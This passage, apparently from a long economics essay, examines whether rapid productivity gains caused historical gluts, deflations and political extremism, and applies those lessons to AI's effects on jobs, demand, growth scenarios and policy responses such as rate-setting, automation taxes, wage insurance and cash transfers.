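A large rise in productivity does not seem to be enough to cause a general slump. In the 1950s, output per hour on American farms grew about four times as fast as between the wars, and unemployment stayed fairly low. Output per hour in factories grew by only about 4.5% a year in the 1920s. But manufacturing was a much larger part of the economy then than farming was after the war, so we can't tell from these cases how well an economy would absorb very fast progress in most industries at once.

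The elasticity of demand for a product mostly affects the industry that makes it. Demand for food was inelastic both in the 1920s and after 1945, and farm jobs disappeared faster in the later period. Shoppers used the money they saved on food to buy other things, so other industries could grow.

Debt did more to spread the losses. American farmers owed much less after 1945 than in 1929, which helped contain the damage. But farmers also had heavy debts in the 1890s and throughout the 1920s, when there was no lasting general slump. Prices fell under the gold standard for over twenty years before 1896 while output grew. Between 1929 and 1933, defaults, bank failures and a shrinking money supply made one another worse. Chinese solar firms also owe a lot, but China's banks have kept lending, its central bank does not have to defend a gold price, and total spending has slowed instead of collapsing.

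A painful glut in one industry therefore differs from a general slump mainly in whether the losses bring down many lenders and whether the authorities can and do replace the lost spending. The availability of other jobs matters a great deal to people who lose theirs, but it depends partly on the whole economy, as American farm workers found in 1930.

### Why six famous cases are weak evidence

Historians mostly write about gluts that did harm. Suppose costs have fallen sharply in 100 industries, and five of these falls led to crises. Someone who compared those five with only one of the other 95 would conclude that sharp falls in cost usually lead to crises.

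The six cases also overlap, since the farm crisis after 1929 was part of the Great Depression. Heavy farm debt and the gold standard occurred together in three of the six, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Government responses also make shocks look milder than they were. If cheaper production would have cut total spending by 5% and the government offsets four points of that, the recorded fall is only 1%. The decades after 1945 may look calm partly because governments remembered the 1930s and supported farm incomes.

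### Falling prices and growth in 38 economies

Larger datasets are less biased toward famous cases because they include countries where nothing memorable happened. But they cover falling prices rather than gluts, so they are only an indirect test of the pattern.

Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015), in *The costs of deflations*, used records from up to 38 economies between 1870 and 2013. They looked for peaks in consumer prices, meaning years when prices were higher than in the five years before and the five years after. Then they compared the growth of output per person on either side of each peak:

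| | Number of peaks | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1870–1913 | 32 | 1.7% | 1.1% | −0.6 |
| Between the wars | 12 | 3.0% | −0.6% | −3.6 |
| After the Second World War | 4 | 2.6% | 2.9% | +0.3 |

Only the difference in the interwar period is too large to be due to chance. The four postwar peaks (two in Japan, one in China and one in Hong Kong) are too few to show much.

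Even between the wars, output did not always fall when prices did. Output per person grew by an average of 2.3% in deflationary years between 1920 and 1928, but shrank by an average of 0.8% in deflationary years between 1929 and 1938. The size of the price fall also does little to explain why some countries suffered more than others in the Depression. Consumer prices fell by similar amounts in 15 countries, typically about 18% between 1929 and 1933, but output fell by about 7% in the median country and by several times as much in the United States.

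The economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe reached a similar conclusion in 2004. They divided at least a century of data from each of 17 countries into five-year periods, and called a period a depression if output shrank on average. Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*, from an institute that promotes free-market economics, reports their results. Between 1929 and 1934, all 16 countries with data had deflation, but only eight had a depression. In the other periods, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression, and 21 of 29 depressions without deflation.

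Five-year averages can hide a severe slump if a recovery follows quickly. Atkeson and Kehoe also warned that they had not controlled for anything else that affects growth. They found that, across all periods, growth was only 0.08 percentage points lower for each percentage point that inflation was lower. Mises Daily concludes that even a 30% yearly fall in prices would not cause a depression in an economy growing by 3%. This goes well beyond what the data can support, because most of the deflations studied were mild, and a 30% fall would bankrupt many more borrowers than a 2% fall.

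A single straight line may also misrepresent the data. Very high inflation can hurt growth too, so a line fitted to all the figures can look almost flat even if deflation does harm. *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link* (Benhabib, 2006) therefore uses a model in which growth can rise with inflation when inflation is negative or moderate, and fall with it when inflation is high.

### What the averages hide

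A more basic objection is that these studies average deflations with different causes. Suppose growth is normally 2%. In half of all deflations, cheaper production raises it to 3.5%, and in the other half, falling spending lowers it to 0.5%. Average growth during deflations is still 2%, so deflation looks harmless even though half of the cases were damaging.

It is hard to sort deflations before 1896 into good and bad, because cheaper production and scarce money lowered prices at the same time. The effects also differed between countries. Bordo and Redish found in *Is Deflation depressing?* that changes in the money supply influenced output more in Canada than in the United States.

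According to Bruegel's *The deflation naysayers*, North American economies shrank in the average deflationary year, while European economies grew faster in deflations than in inflations. The article also cites an objection from the news service Eurointelligence that a two-hundred-year average is a poor guide to policy today because it combines periods with very different growth rates and monetary systems.

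The choice of price index matters too. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2017), in *Should the dangers of deflation be dismissed?*, repeated the work of Borio and his coauthors with other measures of deflation. Kaufmann notes that the link between deflation and weak growth is stronger with wholesale prices than with consumer prices, perhaps because nineteenth-century records of wholesale prices are better. He also found that in years of deflation, British unemployment was higher, and consumption and investment grew more slowly. As with his American results, recessions may have caused some of the deflation.

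Falling prices alone are therefore a poor warning sign. They were harmless in many countries for long periods, but the studies don't show that deflation caused by falling spending is harmless.

### House prices, share prices and debt

Falling house and share prices are a better warning sign than falling consumer prices. Borio and colleagues analysed peaks in all three together. Output per person grew by about 10 percentage points less in total over the five years after a peak in house prices than over the five years before. The figure for share prices was similar. Once they allowed for both, falling consumer prices had no clear link with slower growth, even between the wars. House prices mattered especially after 1945, probably because banks were lending more against homes.

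Part of the link may be reverse causation, since investors sell shares when they expect a slump. Still, the result is consistent with the fall in American land prices in the 1920s and the Chinese property slump.

Japan had both kinds of deflation, one after the other. Its share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and consumer prices fell by a total of 4% between 1998 and 2012. *The costs of deflations* reports that output per person grew by 6% between 1991 and 2000 and by 10% between 2000 and 2013. That is about 0.7% a year in both periods, so the mild deflation does not seem to have made things much worse or better. The paper concludes that growth rose after consumer prices began to fall, but the second period was four years longer than the first.

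Fisher's theory predicts that falling consumer prices should do more harm where people owe more. Borio and his coauthors found little evidence of this, but they found that falling house prices did more harm when private debt had grown well above its long-run trend. To explain the difference, they compared the sums involved in the United States. In the 2008 crisis, Americans lost about $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares. If consumer prices had fallen by 1% a year for three years, the real value of all public and private debt would have risen by only about $1.1 trillion, and creditors would have gained what debtors lost.

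This is convincing for mild deflation, but Fisher was writing about severe deflation. If prices had fallen by 24%, as they did between 1929 and 1933, the same debts would have grown by about $11 trillion in real terms, as much as the loss on shares. The test is also weak for the period Fisher had in mind, because only five of the interwar peaks in consumer prices had enough data.

### Slumps and extremist parties

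*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) tests whether economic collapse usually brings extremists to power, as the Nazis' rise might suggest. It covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 and counts the votes for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system.

Far-right parties gained where the economy had done badly for three years or more, but a single bad year had no reliable effect. In countries that had such parties, their vote share was about 1.75 percentage points higher when growth over three years was about 13 points lower. Lower growth had no measurable effect on the Communist vote, perhaps because from 1928 Communist parties treated Social Democrats as their main enemy and refused to cooperate with them.

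After 1929, a country's history affected its far-right vote at least as much as its economy did. That vote rose by more than 8 percentage points in countries that had lost the First World War, even excluding Germany, and by about 2.5 points in the others. It rose by less than 1.5 points in countries that had been democracies before 1914, where a bad economy had almost no effect on it.

De Bromhead and colleagues' estimates predict a 7.8-point rise in the far-right vote for a new democracy with a slump as deep as Germany's. The German far-right vote rose by 19 points between 1928 and 1932 on one definition and by about twice that on another, so the economy explains at most about two-fifths of the increase. Extremists could also have frightened investors and deepened the slump, but the researchers found a similar result when they used growth up to a year before each election.

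Financial crises seem to be more politically dangerous than other slumps. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870, and report in VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises* that the far-right vote share rose by about a third on average in the five years after a banking crisis, for example from 6% to 8%. DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, quotes their finding that ordinary recessions and severe shocks outside finance did not have these effects. Cohen-Setton adds that most of the political effects faded within ten years. But a party can use its gains to abolish elections before the effects fade, as the Nazis did.

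### National hardship or particular losses

Much of the unrest in the six cases came from groups that were losing while the country as a whole was not. They included laborers who broke threshing machines, indebted farmers who voted for Bryan, and voters who moved toward the Republicans in areas that had lost factories to Chinese imports.

Heavy losses did not always lead to protest. Hand spinners, who mostly worked at home, soon stopped protesting. Counties with severe drought gave William Jennings Bryan fewer votes. The Nazis, who blamed the crisis on Danatbank's Jewish manager, gained much more from that bank's failure than from Dresdner Bank's. People seem more likely to revolt when they can organize and when somebody offers them a culprit or a remedy.

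National hardship matters too. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions between 1919 and 2009. Ponticelli and Voth mostly found more unrest when growth was lower, according to de Bromhead and colleagues.

These results depend partly on what researchers compared. Comparing counties would miss a fear of unemployment that affected the whole country equally, and comparing countries misses a ruined town in a prosperous nation. Given these limits, the losses of particular groups and places best explain where protest breaks out, and they can cause it without a general slump. Large gains for parties that want to end democracy have required more than such losses, usually years of national hardship or a banking crisis in a country where democracy was new.

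## Where AI differs from earlier machines

Earlier machines mostly replaced people in one kind of work at a time. Hand spinners took up weaving, and farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. AI could replace people in many occupations at once, including the ones displaced workers would otherwise move into. It also differs in how fast it may spread, what it produces and who owns it. Some of these differences make a collapse in demand more likely than in the past, and others less likely.

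### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that workers would lose their importance in production as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, even though railroads and the telegraph had taken over some of their work. By 1960 only 3 million were left.

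For a long time, new technology created work for horses for the same reasons that it created work for people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but people shipped far more goods once they had canals. Within three years of a railway opening between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines eventually ended this growth by doing almost everything that horses could do.

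New work for people was already appearing more slowly before AI. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 but appeared half as fast between 1987 and 2017.

A common reply to Leontief relies on comparative advantage. Even if AI does everything better than people, computing power is scarce, so it is best used where AI's lead is largest. In Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a radiologist keeps talking to patients because the computing power AI would need for those conversations could examine thousands of scans instead.

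Horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose that in a day a tractor can plow 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles of hauling, and a horse can plow 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time for another 10 ton-miles of hauling. But if keeping the horse for a day costs more than that hauling is worth, the farmer is better off without the horse.

Computing costs put a similar limit on wages. If the cost of the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work falls from $40 to $2, so does the most an employer will pay for that hour. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* claims only that good jobs for everyone are possible, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that nothing guarantees enough jobs or decent pay. Cheaper goods would help, but perhaps not enough. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and machines still replaced horses.

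In a discussion of the horse article, its author suggests a simple model of when wages would fall. Investors can buy either tools for people or machines that work alone:

output = *A*ₕ*L*^α*K*ₕ^(1 − α) + *A*ᵣ*K*ᵣ

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K*ₕ their tools, *K*ᵣ the machines that work alone, and *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ the productivity of the two methods. Workers receive a share α of what they and their tools produce. If investors choose whichever method pays better, real wages grow each year by

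(growth of *A*ₕ − (1 − α) × growth of *A*ᵣ) ÷ α

If α is two-thirds and people with tools become 1.5% more productive each year, wages rise by 0.75% a year when the machines improve by 3% a year, but fall by 2.75% when they improve by 10%. The model assumes that customers don't care who did the work.

Customers often care whether a person does the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee making, decided that this was a mistake and hired more baristas. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Teachers, nurses and therapists may also be hard to replace because people want a human in those roles. But this preference may not preserve many jobs. Some work, such as racing, still requires horses, but it employs only a small fraction of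 the number that once worked. How much work remains for people depends on how much human service customers want and can afford.

Workers displaced by AI could also turn to physical work. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe toddlers before it could take over completely. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that people keep some essential physical work if replacing all of it would take more computing power than exists. The proof does not show how well that work would pay. Moving everyone into physical jobs quickly would also be hard, because 62% of American workers are in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

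The comparison with horses leaves out workers' spending, since horses bought nothing. When engines replaced horses, the main loss of demand was for oats and hay, which added to the farm surplus of the 1920s. Wages pay for most household spending, so a general substitute for workers would remove far more demand. If AI becomes such a substitute, a collapse would be more likely than with earlier machines.

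### How fast AI is spreading

Power looms took about 30 years from the first successful patent to match the output of Britain's hand weavers. Tractors went from about a tenth to two-thirds of American farm horsepower in two decades, and mechanical pickers were harvesting most of the cotton crop within about sixteen years.

AI has reached many firms quickly but does little of their work. Korinek and colleagues report that companies employing 32% of American workers used AI in late 2025. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI was useful for 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it about 10% of the time they did those tasks. Together, these estimates imply that AI was used for about 1.4% of all work. By comparison, power looms could do about 2% of cotton weaving ten years after the first successful patent. AI has therefore spread faster, and across the whole economy, although much of its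 use helps workers instead of replacing them.

A technology can be capable long before it is widely used, because firms must reorganize to benefit from it. Steam power required factories, and electricity required new production lines. Kishtainy cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam did little for British productivity until after 1830. The gains from computers came faster, so AI's may come faster still. But computers also disappointed people who expected growth to accelerate. In the late 1960s, an economist could have cited better education and cheap computing to predict that growth would double, but American growth slumped instead (Harford 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*).

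AI's slow spread so far makes a collapse less likely, but the pace could still pick up suddenly. Cotton planters in the Mississippi Delta kept their field hands until good weedkillers arrived, and then needed few of them. The same could happen with AI once it can do the last parts of a job, especially since firms can get better software without building a new factory.

### Growth of 2% or 15%

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, worked out what different speeds would mean for the United States by 2030. In their model, AI takes over or assists with tasks in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, but employers create those jobs only gradually. The three scenarios are illustrations, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them:

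| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Yearly growth in output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
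| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of work rises more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Unemployment depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If pay in cognitive jobs could fall freely, it would drop by 42% and overall unemployment would be only 3.1%. Pay in other jobs rises because workers there become scarce, but the model leaves out advances in robotics that could automate some of those jobs too.

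More importantly, spending in the model never falls short of output, so, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show layoffs reducing demand and causing more layoffs. The 11.9% unemployment in the extreme scenario comes only from the time people need to change jobs, and a fall in spending would raise it further.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said American output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario (International Business Times, *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP*, 2026).

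Moll and Imas think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, close to their baseline of 4% to 5%, while becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%. They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

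They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together. First, AI must automate work quickly throughout the economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on what it automates. Third, somebody must be able to buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Fourth, cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain. Fifth, AI must greatly speed up research. If each had an independent 70% chance, all five would happen only 17% of the time. But faster research would also speed up automation, so the conditions are not independent and 17% is too low. The list is still useful because it includes demand as a condition for growth instead of assuming it.

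The economist Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that studies such as the Anthropic scenarios focus on supply and seldom address what people will want the extra productivity for. In her view, growth comes from meeting unmet needs, and a technology stops driving growth once it has solved the problem. Electricity generation is about 2% of British output and printing 0.5%, although the economy could not work without them. These examples are a good reason to doubt that AI will keep growing as a share of the economy. They aren't evidence that total spending will collapse, because people bought more of other things as the shares of electricity and printing shrank.

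### Like cloth in 1810 or food in 1950

Cheaper cloth meant more work in 1810, because demand for it was elastic, while cheaper food drove people off the land in the 1950s. AI's products may include both kinds. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation about the economics of advanced AI, one speaker says, "We don't have data on consumer demand elasticities." For now, predictions about particular products rest mostly on guesswork:

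- Software is probably most like early cloth. Many small firms and households have tasks for which a custom program would be useful but has always been too expensive.
- Demand for entertainment has a limit in people's free time. Someone with four free hours a day can't watch more than four hours of films even if they cost nothing, though they may pay more for a live concert.
- Demand for care could grow a lot, because many people would like more attention than they can afford. But patients may want that attention from a person, and governments or insurers often decide how much to buy.
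- Demand for research depends on what firms and governments can do with the results. A thousand cheap ideas for drugs are worth little if a company can afford to test only ten.

Demand can also be elastic at first and inelastic later. Coyle notes that Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year before the printing press, and millions of books a year within half a century of it. She also notes that paying for an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second in the late twentieth. To keep spending the same share of their income on light, people would have had to buy over 20,000 times as much, but at some point every room was bright enough.

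Even elastic demand may not create jobs this time. Power looms made cloth cheaper, but they still needed people to tend them, so making more cloth took more workers. If AI can write a program without help, it can write a thousand more without adding jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make this point about horses, which gained no work from the enormous growth in transport after 1910.

Jobs then depend on what else people buy as they get richer. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of the historical movement between farming, industry and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for education, entertainment and eating out. Demand for human services should therefore grow if AI makes most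 people richer. If only a few people get richer, each of them would have to hire many more tutors and chefs to support as many jobs.

### Why housing and care limit both growth and falling prices

Productivity grows slowly in some kinds of work. A nurse can wash only so many patients in a day. Land in a popular city also stays scarce, even if robots can build the houses. As the rest of the economy becomes more productive, such things become relatively expensive and take a larger share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

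Slow-improving work also holds back growth. Suppose the economy needs two equally important kinds of work. With the same assumption that Korinek and colleagues make about how poorly one task substitutes for another,

output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each kind of work compared with today. If AI does ten times as much of the first and the second stays the same, output rises by only 82%. Even an unlimited amount of the first would only double it. But if everyone who used to do the first kind moves to the second and doubles it, output can quadruple. Growth therefore depends on whether displaced workers find a place in the slow sectors as well as on how good AI becomes.

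The economist Charles Jones, one of Korinek's coauthors, calls such tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti find that, because of weak links, automation makes growth accelerate "remarkably" slowly. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its model usually produces a huge acceleration even with much tighter bottlenecks. But Epoch AI's researchers also say the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 is far too aggressive, so the model is weak evidence against Jones.

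The slow sectors also limit how far the general price level can fall. If 40% of household spending goes on products that become 90% cheaper and nothing else changes, the cost of living falls by 36%. If housing, care and everything else become 20% more expensive at the same time, the cost of living falls by 24%.

This makes a general glut less likely, because people still have plenty to buy and some of it takes human work. The slow sectors are less helpful to someone who has lost an office job, because that person still has to pay rent even if software is cheap.

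### Whether owners can replace workers as customers

In the extreme scenario, American output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost the same. All the extra income goes to owners of capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth, so most of the gain would go to people who are already well off.

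If output without AI is 100, workers receive about 60 and owners 40. With AI, workers still receive about 60, but owners receive about 72. Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners 20%, as in Imas's example of a demand collapse. Their combined consumption then rises from 62 to about 68, while output rises by 32. Investment, government, foreign customers or additional spending by owners would have to absorb the other 26.

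Investment could absorb more than that for a few years. The economy in the model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of output and ends with 56% more than it would have had without AI. Building the extra capital in three and a half years would take more than half of each year's output, on top of normal investment. During that time, the economy would be short of chips and builders rather than customers. It also seems unlikely that a country could build so much so fast, even with imported equipment. When Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is harder to supply, output in 2030 is only 21% higher than without AI and the average wage is 9% lower.

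Ownership makes a shortage of demand more likely in the long run, once the building slows down, than during the boom. In the example, consumption out of income has fallen from 62% to 52% of output. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, as the model assumes, and the rest of the economy's needs grow by 2%, investment has to be about 29% of output instead of 24%. The extra investment replaces half of the lost consumption. Chips become outdated faster than most capital, so companies that keep replacing them might close more of the gap, and lower interest rates could also help.

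For now, AI investment is supporting demand. The head of the IMF said in October 2026 that spending on AI was keeping global growth near 3% (Stan, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, 2026). Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks high share prices have done more than AI investment to support American spending, but are even more fragile. If AI profits disappointed investors, share prices and investment would probably fall together, so shareholders would spend less just as builders lost orders.

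## Which policies worked, and what they suggest for AI

If AI investment and share prices fell together, the most urgent task would be to stop total spending from falling with them. The six episodes show fairly clearly how to do that. They offer less support for limiting output. They include few serious attempts to help people who lost their work, and almost nobody tried to give those people a share in the new machines.

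### Keeping up total spending

Countries that left the gold standard early in the 1930s recovered sooner, largely because their central banks could then stop prices and spending from falling. Central banks now already have this freedom, but they still have to decide how to respond when AI makes goods cheaper.

Suppose AI raises output by 5% in a year. To reach 2% inflation, total spending has to grow by about 7%. If it grows by 4% instead, prices fall by about 1%. The economist George Selgin defended such price declines in *Less Than Zero* (1997) because firms' costs fall too. Total income still rises by 4% in money terms, so the average borrower can keep up with a loan. Most central banks prefer positive inflation because it keeps interest rates further above zero, which leaves more room to cut them in a slump. Either approach can work as long as spending keeps growing, so cheaper production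 alone is not a reason to cut rates.

New technology can be a reason to raise interest rates, because demand can grow before the extra output arrives. Firms that expect the technology to be profitable borrow to invest, and people who expect to be richer spend more.

The Federal Reserve faced this problem in the late 1990s. In 1996 several officials wanted to raise rates because unemployment was low. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed, and persuaded them to wait. Productivity growth did rise, from about 1.5% a year to more than 2.5%. Unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000, while prices other than food and energy rose by only 2% to 3% a year. Cheap imports also helped keep inflation low. The episode is a good argument against raising rates just because unemployment is low. But the Fed's main rate was above 5% for most of this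 period and reached 6.5% in 2000, so the episode offers little support for very low rates during an investment boom.

Fed chairman Kevin Warsh argued before taking office that AI could strongly hold down inflation (Schmedders, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*, 2026). If so, the Fed might be able to lower rates. Many of his colleagues instead blame data centers for rising prices (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026). In October 2026 the Fed left its rate at 3.75% to 4%, although two officials wanted to raise it (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Nearly all the officials expected a quarter-point rise in December (ABC News, *Fed minutes*, 2026).

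Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Chairman Warsh's view a long-run bet and says AI is adding to inflation now. This seems right, since the AI boom has so far added more to demand than to supply, though Warsh could still be right about later years.

Interest rates also affect the whole economy, which is a problem when AI affects only part of it. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which only one of two sectors adopts AI. Wages cannot fall at first, so the AI sector lays people off. Lower interest rates raise demand for its products and restore the jobs, but they also raise demand in the other sector, where everybody already has work, so prices there rise.

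The size of the rate cut depends on what AI does. If it makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, a cut of 1.48 percentage points restores full employment. If it takes over tasks and has the same effect on output, the cut has to be 3.34 points. From 3.75%, the larger cut would leave the Fed's rate at about 0.4%, with almost no room for another. When AI makes workers more productive, falling prices in the AI sector can hide rising prices elsewhere, so a central bank that watched only average inflation would miss the increases. Brault and colleagues warn that very low rates could delay workers' moves to other sectors.

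Fornaro and Wolf explain why automation might raise inflation even as people lose jobs. Employers need fewer workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. If employers can't cut money wages, real wages fall only when prices rise. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. They therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which reduce firms' costs and leave workers with more to spend.

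Governments may have to do more in an AI bust than they did after the telecom crash. The Fed cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001, which is more than its entire rate in late 2026. If rates reached zero, the government could still send money to households or pay for public works. The recovery from the Great Depression suggests that such spending has to be large and should not stop early.

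### Burning coffee in Brazil

Attempts to limit output, such as the American cotton plow-up, the industrial codes of 1933 and China's recent price floors, had mixed effects on prices. When they raised prices, owners of land and factories gained most, and workers often lost.

Brazil grew more than half of the world's coffee, and its farmers planted many new trees in the 1920s. The price fell from about 22 cents a pound in 1929 to 8 cents in 1931. The government bought the surplus and burned it or dumped it at sea. By 1944 it had destroyed about 78 million bags of 60 kilograms, roughly three years of world consumption.

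The Brazilian economist Celso Furtado argued in 1959 that the policy helped mainly because it kept up incomes. If planters had left the coffee on the trees, supply would have fallen just as much, but nobody would have paid the pickers. Because the government bought the harvest, planters kept their workers, who spent their wages in Brazil. The falling currency made imports expensive, so much of this money went to Brazilian factories. The economy shrank by only about 5% between 1929 and 1931 and was growing quickly by 1933.

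The historian Carlos Manuel Peláez objected that taxes on coffee exports funded much of the program, so the government was partly giving planters back their own money. Others replied that foreign buyers bore some of the tax and that the government also created new money. Furtado probably overstated the effect, but his distinction is useful and fits the American evidence that payments to grow less did little for local shops, while relief spending raised their sales. Brazil could have supported incomes by paying people to do something useful or giving them money, without wasting labor on coffee that nobody would drink. Its purchases also kept prices high enough to encourage Colombia and other countries to grow more.

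### Ways to tax automation

Nobody proposes burning surplus software. The closest counterpart for AI is a tax that makes firms automate less.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals to tax robots, AI chips, the energy that AI uses, capital income in general, and tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have shown interest in token taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year, and at that rate a fixed tax per token would soon exceed the price. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 tax on them is 10% of the price. A year later they would cost 5 cents, and the same tax would be 20 times the price. AI companies could also change what counts as a token. A tax on the value of AI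 services would avoid both problems, though companies might shift their profits abroad or bundle AI with other products.

Robots are easier to count, but a robot tax would miss the software that replaces office workers. South Korea instead made automation more expensive by reducing a tax credit for firms that invested in it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that this may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites critics who think such taxes are hard to define and administer.

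Economists also disagree about when to tax automation. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes one study that favors a robot tax while displaced workers cannot change occupations, and another that favors subsidies when automation is new and a tax only later. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

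Governments could start by removing tax advantages for machines. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and AI that does the same job costs $110. With a 15% payroll tax, the worker costs $115, so the firm chooses AI even though it uses more resources. Lower payroll taxes would correct this without requiring a definition of a robot or a token. They would also support workers' incomes, as Fornaro and Wolf recommend, although governments would need to replace the lost revenue.

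### Retraining, wage insurance and cash

Governments in the six episodes mostly did little to help displaced workers, so programs outside these episodes offer better evidence on how to help them.

Retraining has a mixed record. In a large American experiment that began in 2011, people who could get funding for training earned no more after 30 months than people who could get only job counseling. Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports. He compared people whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators. Those who got into the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no longer higher.

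Programs that train people for specific jobs with local employers do better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that earnings rose by roughly a tenth to a third. The programs screened applicants for motivation and basic skills and mostly served low-wage workers, so they may help a 50-year-old lawyer less. AI could also take over the new job before the training has paid for itself.

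Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paying job part of the wages they lose. The American version covered workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to trade. It paid half the lost wages for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 received $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those eligible for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, and they earned about a quarter more over four years. The extra taxes they paid covered the cost. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s had a smaller effect, raising full-time employment after six months by about 4 percentage points.

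The limits would have to be much higher for office workers. The product manager in the CitriniResearch memo, whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000, would lose $270,000 over two years and receive $10,000. The American program also stopped accepting new workers in 2022.

All of these programs work best when employers are hiring. In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that young people who got help with their job search gained work partly at the expense of those who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. In a general slump, retraining may mostly change who is unemployed.

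Cash helps people whether or not they find work. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They spent about $310 a month more than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and worked one to two fewer hours a week. The earnings they lost were a small part of the transfer. But $12,000 a year would replace a much smaller share of an engineer's salary than of a cleaner's, and the study can't show how prices and wages would change if everybody received the money.

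According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the AI company Anthropic has published policy proposals for three levels of unemployment and pledged $350 million for research and reskilling. At $10,000 a person, the full $350 million would train 35,000 people.

### A public stake in AI

In the six episodes, the Danish dairy cooperatives came closest to shared ownership of the new machines. Their members did well, but they already owned farms, so the Alaska Permanent Fund is a better guide to what a public fund might do for people who own little.

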